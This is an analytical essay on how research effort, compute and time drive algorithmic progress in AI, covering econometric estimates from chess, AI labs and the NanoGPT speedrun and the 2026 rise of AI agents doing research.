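Because of scale-dependence, part of the yearly gain g in the time law comes from the growth of training runs. If runs stayed the same size, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing, and measured progress would slow. A forecast that extended the old trend would then be too high.

The cumulative-effort law has a similar problem. Gains from old inventions grow as training runs get larger, without any new ideas, so they are one of the outside causes that inflate the fitted exponent in Nordhaus's formula. Forethought's comparison of gains with growing and fixed compute suggests that about half of past growth, on a logarithmic scale, depended on larger runs. The exponent of 1.58 in the earlier illustration would then fall to 0.79 at fixed compute.

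With that exponent and no growth in training runs, the effort law would predict that a tenfold jump in research effort raises efficiency 5.2-fold in the first year instead of 27-fold. The time law would predict a 1.7-fold gain instead of 3-fold. The difference between the two predictions would shrink from a factor of nine to a factor of three, which would be much harder to detect in noisy data.

That adjustment may be too large for estimates that compare a model with its immediate predecessor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company retrains the 2026 design with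 only 10^25 FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare successive models in roughly this way, which would keep the bias small, and he asks them to publish the retrained results.

Scale-dependence could also make research more productive. If nobody had invented the Transformer until now, its first use in a large model would immediately bring an advantage that in reality took years to build up. The advantage would also be easier to recognise, because even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may likewise make further methods worth finding. The exponent in the cumulative-effort law would then depend on the size of training runs, and a value estimated from past, smaller runs could be too low for research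 at 10^26 FLOP.

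## Statistical estimates of what research effort buys

Retraining old and new models shows how much compute an invention saves, but not how much research it took to find the invention. To learn that, economists add research effort to the equation for progress and check whether it predicts the results better than elapsed time does. In the Jones formula, they test whether λ, the exponent on effort, differs from zero. Many estimates of the return on research now exist, but very few include this test. Most are based on the assumption that effort drives progress and measure only how strongly it does so.

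### Ever more researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Computer chips improved at a steady yearly rate, but the industry needed more and more researchers to maintain it. The paper found the same pattern in agriculture, drug development and the American economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that from 1948 to 2014, American productivity rose by an average of 1.41% a year while research effort rose by 5.15% a year. Over that period, productivity grew about 2.5-fold and research effort nearly 30-fold.

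Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. If effort drives progress, each researcher adds less than before, and growth has held up only because the research workforce kept expanding. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated β at about 3.1 for the whole economy. That makes r about 0.32, so doubling cumulative research would raise productivity by about 25%.

All of these figures are consistent with the time law. Under that law, productivity would have grown by 1.41% a year with any number of researchers, and the country could simply have hired more of them as it got richer. When growth is steady and the number of researchers rises, growth per researcher always falls, even if research has no effect. The decline that Bloom and colleagues found is therefore evidence that ideas are getting harder to find only if λ is above zero, which they assumed.

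People who agree that research matters can still fit different exponents to the same history. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31, almost the same as before. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose tenfold, the pace of progress would at first rise tenfold with a λ of 1 and only 5.6-fold with a λ of 0.75.

### Sixty-seven years of data worth about three

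Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ from the American data instead of assuming it. They ran into collinearity, which also ruined the forecasts from Nordhaus's formula. Research effort should speed progress up and the level of productivity already reached should slow it down, but the two rise together, with a correlation of 0.974.

A rule of thumb shows how much information this destroys. To estimate the two exponents separately, the effective number of data points is roughly

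N × (1 − ρ²)

where N is the actual number and ρ is the correlation. With 67 yearly figures and a correlation of 0.974, the result is about 3. More years of similar data would help very little.

The best fit had a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The researchers refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and six of the refits gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slows progress. Without those six, r is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The data are thus fairly informative about the ratio of the exponents, assuming that research helps, but they provide little evidence on whether it does.

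The direct test gave a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if research had no effect, adding it to the model would still improve the fit by at least this much about 13% of the time. The refits suggest a figure nearer 6%, still above the usual 5% threshold. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research influences productivity, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

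The American record is compatible with both laws. With so little effective data, the test would often miss a real effect, and a λ of 1 is well within one standard error of the best fit.

### What the chess data show

The data for computer chess are much better. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a public platform called Fishtest. On the advice of a major contributor to the project, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

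To estimate efficiency, they started with Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Stockfish plays better when it has more computing time, so they converted each rating gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, with 99 Elo points counting as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 data points from roughly a decade of development.

Tests and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, so the fit could estimate the two exponents separately. It put λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07), which makes r about 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The test rejected the hypothesis that effort is irrelevant (λ = 0), with a p-value of about 0.004.

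As a further check, the researchers fitted two models to the first 80% of the data, one with λ fixed at zero and one with λ free to vary, and compared them on the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 natural-log units, making the held-out data about 16 times as probable. Erdil and colleagues consider this a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the fitting period would include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. With an earlier cut-off, the result depended on which model happened to assign a higher probability to large jumps.

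The chess result is the best direct evidence against a pure time law in software. It is also evidence against a pure cumulative-effort law, which requires λ to be 1. With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests per day makes progress only 31% faster. By the formula from the earlier crash-programme example, if the project had done ten years of testing in one year, it would have added about 25% as much to A^β as the same testing spread over ten years. The figure would be 100% under the effort law and 10% under the time law, so by this measure chess progress was closer to the time law.

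The value of 0.39 may not apply directly to AI. It comes from one program, and tests per day measure the number of experiments, not the quality of the ideas tested. If the number of tests is only a rough guide to real effort, the estimate of λ is probably too low. Erdil and colleagues also warn that estimates of both exponents can change substantially with how a model represents random shocks.

### Why dividing growth rates can mislead

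A common shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83.

The shortcut assumes a steady path, on which harder ideas exactly offset growing effort. Under the Jones formula, the growth rate of efficiency itself changes at a rate of

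λ × (growth of effort) − β × (growth of efficiency)

On a steady path this is zero. With the fitted exponents and average growth rates for Stockfish, it is

0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55 = −0.17

According to the model, the pace of improvement was falling by about 17% a year as developers worked through relatively easy gains. With testing growing by 23% a year, they could have sustained a pace of only 0.83 × 0.23, or about 19% a year. The shortcut treats the temporary 55% as permanent and so overstates the return on effort.

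Erdil and colleagues show that the shortcut works better when λ is large and effort rises without interruption. For the American economy, it gives 0.27, close to their fuller estimate of 0.25. But in most fields nobody knows λ, so it is hard to tell whether the shortcut is reliable.

### Fields with only one growth rate

The Jones formula has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so fitting it requires efficiency measurements from at least four dates, but most areas of software have only an average growth rate over several years. Erdil and colleagues studied four such fields with Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values and narrow it using the data. They measured effort by counting the distinct authors who had published in each field.

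| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

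(SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.)

These estimates can't test whether effort matters, because the starting assumptions allowed only positive values of λ. They also leave the size of λ very uncertain. The starting distribution had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7. With the data included, the range for computer vision was still 0.29 to 6.0.

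Even the growth rates are rough. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling for SAT solvers by combining a paper's remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law. Their estimate of the return on research therefore relies partly on a trend that describes chip progress as a function of time.

The figures for these fields also measure different things. The computer vision figure is about the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure is about how much practice a system needs to learn a game. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess than on these four fields because chess has the best data.

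### Estimates for language models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using publication counts to measure effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models had the highest, at 1.89. The 90% intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

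These numbers appear often in the debate about AI research. To calculate them, Ho and Whitfill assumed that efficiency grew at a constant rate, because they had only an average rate for each field. Constant growth fits the time law exactly, however the number of papers changed. They therefore assumed that effort drives progress and did not test it.

The separate exponents are harder to believe than r. Chan and colleagues average them across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. By the earlier formula, that λ would make 1,000 people working for one year add 2.5 times as much to A^β as 100 people working for ten years. This would happen only if the benefits of working side by side outweighed all the losses from duplicated effort and waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill themselves regard an exponent above 1 as unrealistic and blame the limited data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the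 Intelligence Explosion* rules out such values by assumption.

### Estimates from inside the laboratories

Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that doesn't rely on publications. They measured research effort by combining OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year (1.3 in natural logarithms) and staff about 2.3-fold (0.85). They assumed that training efficiency grew 3-fold a year (1.1).

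To combine the two inputs, they needed to know how much each contributes. Economists often use shares of spending for this. If a company could get more research from an extra dollar of computing than from an extra dollar of salaries, it would move money from one to the other until the difference disappeared. At that point, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows mathematically, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. Adjustments for share-based pay and non-research staff raised this to about 75%, so Ho and Whitfill used 67%. The estimate is then

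r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is the return when both labour and compute grow. If AI systems took over researchers' work but the company had no additional chips for experiments, only labour would grow. On the same assumptions, the return to labour alone is a third of the total, or about 0.32. The publication-based estimates would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. How far this reduction is justified depends on whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute.

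Other recent estimates for AI laboratories are similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency, staff and computing power all roughly triple each year, which gives an r of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Its efficiency figure mainly measures the efficiency of running models, whereas the other two estimates use the efficiency of training them.

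The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use similar growth rates. If training efficiency has improved 10-fold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 overview, Ho and Whitfill's calculation gives an r of 2.0. The growth in research effort, which is the denominator of r, is also uncertain. Public staff counts include people who do no research, and laboratories publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use for AI agents that help with research. If this new source of effort has grown quickly, total effort has grown faster than these estimates assume, and the true r is lower.

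All three estimates also divide one growth rate by another, so by Sahal's algebra they would have the same values even if efficiency improved with time alone.

### A speed contest with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a detailed public record of one small part of AI research. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

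In a later analysis, METR (2026) estimated how much work went into these gains. Interviews with two frequent contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of labour, and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each contribution gave a roughly similar figure. Both the effort per successful contribution and the average percentage gain seem to have stayed about the same since January 2025. This surprised METR, which had expected improvements to take more work over time.

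If 16 hours of work always makes the program 1% faster, each doubling of its speed takes about 1,100 hours, however fast it already is. In the Jones formula, this means β is zero. With a λ of 1, this is Romer's growth model, which fits neither law. Progress would look as regular as the time law predicts but would depend entirely on effort.

The evidence for it is thin, though. Two people and an AI judge supplied the effort figures, and METR calls the judge's estimates very speculative. The official record also omits failed ideas, so if contributors now go through more failures before each success, the true effort per success has risen. The contributions span little more than a year, which may be too short to reveal a gradual increase in difficulty. Because the contest rewards speed, some of the improvement comes from using the chips better rather than doing fewer operations.

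### When the count misses the research that mattered

All these estimates depend on counting the right research. Bloom and colleagues had to leave out many technologies because they could not do this. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but the relevant research ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They wrote that they "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered it.

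Their measure for the whole American economy also has problems. It divides national spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and much of the spending may have little to do with productivity. Guzey and others objected in 2021 that the findings change under other reasonable measures, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues looked for a close statistical link between research and productivity, which would have partly answered these objections, but did not find one.

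A bad measure of research effort usually makes effort look less important than it is, which may have happened with the patent counts that Magee and colleagues used. A defender of the effort law can therefore blame the data for the failure of the American test, and may well be right. But Erdil and colleagues report that adding any available measure of effort often fails to improve significantly on a model with λ = 0. If bad measures explain every such failure, the tests can't count as support for the effort law either.

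Ideas that cross from one field to another cause a related problem. For example, the Transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. These owe much to research on computer vision, which is left out if we count only papers about language. Counting only OpenAI's staff also leaves out what universities contributed. Ho and Whitfill think that university research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. If total relevant effort grew half as fast as their measure, r would be twice as high.

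The speedrun shows how large this effect can be. METR sorted the contest's records by where each idea came from. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted methods by a further factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest by a factor of 1.6. One participant got a 30% speedup mainly by switching to a newly released software library. The hours spent on the switch were a small part of the research behind the speedup, and most of the rest took place outside the contest.

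Research counts also leave out the effect of growth in computing power. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have often improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, estimates based on papers or staff would attribute to research effort alone gains that also needed more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to make estimates of r too high for a period when computing power grows slowly or not at all. But most estimates also omit gains from post-training and from better tools built around a model, which would make r too low. There is no good evidence on which error is larger.

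### When progress attracts the effort

Research effort may also be a result of progress instead of its cause. Suppose a chess programmer discovers a new method, and hundreds of people then start testing variations of it. Efficiency improves quickly while many tests are being run, and the estimate of λ will be too high because the discovery caused both. If developers instead run more tests when they are stuck, high effort will coincide with slow progress, and the estimate will be too low.

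Reverse causation is a serious problem for Stockfish, where the evidence for an effect of effort is strongest. The standard remedy is to find an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. Military orders came close to playing this role for production in the wartime factories. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument in their research data but found none that was both convincing and well recorded. They accept that correcting for reverse causation could overturn the Stockfish result.

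Progress probably affects research effort even more strongly at AI companies. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, outside investment rather than revenue funds much of the laboratories' spending, and investors' willingness to provide it depends on what they expect AI to achieve. Faster progress may therefore bring in more money, staff and chips.

A controlled experiment would avoid the problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answer for both would come closest to measuring λ. If doubling both inputs doubles a team's progress over the same period, λ is about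 1, and if it raises progress by 40%, λ is about 0.5. But an experiment on a few teams would miss the duplicated work that might appear if every team in the field doubled its inputs at once.

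## People, computing power and waiting time as inputs to research

The estimates so far mostly treat research effort as one quantity, but automation would increase some parts of it faster than others. A company can add AI researchers by running more copies of a model, whereas new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. At 500,000 tokens for one researcher's working day, that is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. How much such a workforce could achieve with today's chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

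### What a thousand times more researchers would add

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If the laboratory barely changes the mix, σ is close to zero.

The usual formula for combining the two inputs is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

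where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ sets the weight of compute. F takes the place of I, research effort, in the Jones formula. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is soon useless without more of the other, as a tenth cook is in a kitchen with one oven. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), which is the form Ho and Whitfill used with a compute share of 67%.

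The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds compute fixed. Each entry is the factor by which research effort rises.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

σ matters much less for small changes in the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58, a difference that few datasets could detect. After a thousandfold increase in researchers, effort is more than 160 times as large at the higher σ as at the lower one.

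### One dataset and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research from what companies chose to buy. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If a company picks the cheapest mix of inputs, then

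ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the fitted line is the estimate of σ. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought far more of it. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 in simulations that allowed for errors in the data. That would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

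Bigger frontier models may need bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs. They measured this number by dividing research compute by training compute, which adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 in the simulations. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

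An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Wages stay level while the price of compute falls to a tenth. A company increases its staff 10-fold and its research compute 4,000-fold, so each researcher has 400 times as much compute, and spending on compute per researcher rises 40-fold. The company has shifted its budget heavily towards the input that became cheaper, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

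Suppose the company's frontier training runs also grew 4,000-fold. A near-frontier experiment now takes 4,000 times as much compute and costs 400 times as much as before. The company can run the same number of these experiments, but it has ten times as many researchers, so each can run only a tenth as many. The price of an experiment rose 400-fold while its use per researcher fell only 10-fold, which implies a σ of about 0.4. Better algorithms would not change the number of experiments the company can run, because they make the experiments and the frontier runs more efficient by the same factor.

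Whitfill and Wu see some merit in each version. The version with raw compute rests on better data, but if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate.

A bigger problem is that companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a figure from one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call this a significant limitation. It is especially damaging to the second version, because a fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Research compute is then always a third of training compute, which the regression already controls for, so it adds no information. The estimate depends only on whether staff numbers varied with relative prices among years with similar training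 compute.

Later figures suggest that the ratio was wrong and that it changes over time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with total spending on research and development compute. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public. The rest, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, therefore cost between 3 and 9 times as much as the final runs. These categories may not match those in the press report. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in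 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The 27 observations don't settle whether compute is a bottleneck, but they show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

### Whether better thinking can replace experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, makes the fullest case against a strong bottleneck. Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy imply that, with compute fixed, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 100. An estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing puts the limit at about 6. Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He argues that abundant labour could make experiments smaller and better designed, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software, and he sees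 little room for comparable savings in a setting like a washing-machine factory.

He also objects to extrapolating the economic estimates so far. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about 2-fold, whereas automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was 6-fold.

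Davidson objects to treating experiments as a fixed input because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, since some methods show their value only in large runs. Davidson replies that over the previous ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total AI compute. The world could therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments, and algorithmic progress should have slowed if those experiments were the bottleneck.

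I think that history is weaker evidence against the bottleneck view than it seems. If a laboratory's total compute grows as fast as its largest run, it can do as many near-frontier experiments as before, whatever happens to the world total. The bottleneck view would be doubtful if progress had held up while the number of these experiments fell inside the leading laboratories, but they keep those records private.

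Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean compute matters little at first. With the equal weights he assumes, 1,000 times the labour would raise effort between 10-fold and 32-fold. With 100,000 times the labour, the increase would be between 20-fold and 316-fold, so the exact value of σ would matter a great deal.

Better evidence on how well small experiments predict large ones would help settle the argument. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and could get better at this with further research. They also acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about what works as the frontier moves further beyond their scale. Two researchers at METR (2026) list experiments, data, training compute and the compute for running models as possible bottlenecks, but don't find the evidence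 for any of them overwhelming.

### How long training runs have to last

More chips would not remove all of the waiting, because some calculations in training need the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can do more runs at once, but each experiment would not become proportionally shorter.

In 2025, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI studied 38 large language models and found that training time for frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs accounted for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. They expected runs to reach a sensible maximum of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

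The maximum exists because a long run ties a company to old methods. Suppose the company wants the best model it can have on a certain date, and a run of T years uses the algorithms and chips available when it starts. With g as the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and of computing power per dollar, the run's effective compute is proportional to

T·e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. Emberson and Edelman took algorithmic progress to be 3-fold a year and hardware progress to be 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.40 and T about 8.6 months, which matches their central estimate.

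By the same formula, faster progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the best run would last 4.6 months, and if it tripled every five weeks, about a month. A shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, which is a drawback, but companies partly choose how long to train and would probably shorten their runs if everything else sped up.

Companies can also shorten the cycle by spreading a run over more chips, or by using an efficiency gain to reach the same capability sooner instead of training a better model. Another option is to keep improving an existing model through post-training. Epoch AI thinks one reason OpenAI did not train GPT-5 on more compute is that it would have taken longer, and OpenAI was under strong pressure from competitors. Frontier runs can still take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear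 how much time these workarounds could save.

A delay does not necessarily stop progress from accelerating. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models the case in which an improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the AI systems that do the research. Without the delay, the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date whenever r is above 1. With any delay, efficiency stays finite at every date, but growth still speeds up. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency is multiplied by r in every period of length D. If r is 1.5 and D is six months, a total gain of 100-fold becomes 1,000-fold after six months and about 32,000-fold after a year.

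### A ceiling on how much research can happen at once

Some discoveries have to come in order. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so a larger workforce in 2015 probably could not have skipped straight to reasoning models. In the Jones formula, however, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time, as long as λ is above zero.

Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, argues that there is always a limit to how much research people can usefully do at one time. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. The limit depends on what he calls "parallelization technology", which is whatever helps researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as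 accurate simulators or Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. Trammell makes this argument in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

Useful effort is then whichever is smaller, the research effort available (I) or the amount that current tools can absorb (P). In the notation of the Jones formula, one can write this as

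(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·min(I, P)^λ

Suppose a laboratory's tools can support at most three times its present research effort. If effort jumps tenfold and λ is 1, the Jones formula predicts that progress will at first be ten times as fast, while Trammell's model predicts three times as fast. If effort jumps a hundredfold, the Jones prediction rises to a hundred times and Trammell's stays at three. In Trammell's model, effort beyond the limit has no effect until the tools improve, so progress responds to it as if λ were zero.

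This weakens the case for applying past estimates of λ to an automated laboratory. Trammell thinks research has usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. If so, the historical data come from below the ceiling and don't show how high it is. For example, the Stockfish estimate of 0.39 comes from a project in which testing grew by 23% a year, and may not hold for a thousandfold increase.

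The ceiling can rise, because research also produces better tools. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the Jones formula's predictions still hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology being improved, progress can still accelerate, though less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth keep accelerating.

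AI systems that do research might start with a much higher ceiling than human researchers. A new copy doesn't need years of education, can begin with everything its predecessor knew, and can read every experiment log. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from these advantages. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. He considers this a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

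*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a softer limit. A growing workforce would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further increase would help less. One of its formulas makes the growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, with no term for ideas becoming harder to find. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million would then only double the growth rate. For the same change, the Jones formula with a λ of 0.75 gives an initial 178-fold increase.

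Hardly anyone has tried to measure these limits. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The speedrun's history may also offer evidence. A large team could have found many of the improvements at once if they would have worked in any order, but extra people would have had to wait if most improvements built on earlier ones.

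### When growth in compute looks like the passage of time

If extra staff can do little without more experiments, the pace of progress depends mainly on experiment compute, and the supply of compute has been rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this spending pays for serving customers, so these figures are only a rough guide to the growth of experiment compute.

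Suppose experiment compute triples every year and is the only input that limits progress. If λ and r are both 1, efficiency also triples every year on the steady path, whether the company hires quickly or slowly. An analyst who measures effort by headcount will find that headcount predicts nothing more once the equation includes the date. The time law will therefore appear to hold, even though research produced all the gains.

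The difference would show if the company stopped adding chips. If experiment compute stayed at its current yearly level, efficiency would rise about 6.5-fold in five years instead of the 243-fold that the time law predicts. A sudden increase in AI researchers would not reveal the difference, because progress limited by compute would continue at its old pace, as the time law also predicts.

Waiting time can produce a similar trend. A laboratory that completes two generations of models a year, each 1.7 times as efficient as the last, improves efficiency about 3-fold a year. More researchers would speed this up only if they found more improvements per generation or shortened the cycle, and a halt in chip purchases might not slow it much. If AI labour grows enormously and the pace of progress hardly changes, the cause could be scarce compute, a fixed cycle or a limit on parallel work. Distinguishing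 these causes would require laboratories' internal records of labour, experiment compute and cycle time, especially from periods when only one of the three departed from its trend.

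## Progress at AI companies since AI began doing research

In 2026, research labour at the leading AI companies began growing faster than its earlier trend. A company might double its staff in a year, but it can start thousands of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) in an afternoon. As agents took on more of the work, progress should have sped up if it depends on research effort, but continued at its old rate if it depends on elapsed time. It is hard to test which happened because of research effort alone, since chips and training methods were also changing and the companies keep most of the relevant records private.

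### How much of the research AI does

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code line by line.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly, estimating in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the estimate depends on what they classified as leading. The percentage also doesn't show how much work the company did in total. The total would have risen by about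 a third if Claude's work was added to everything people were already doing, but not at all if Claude replaced people who then did nothing else.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of model output a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000.

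An hour of agent time may be worth more or less than an hour of a researcher's time. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

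### From lines of code to research effort

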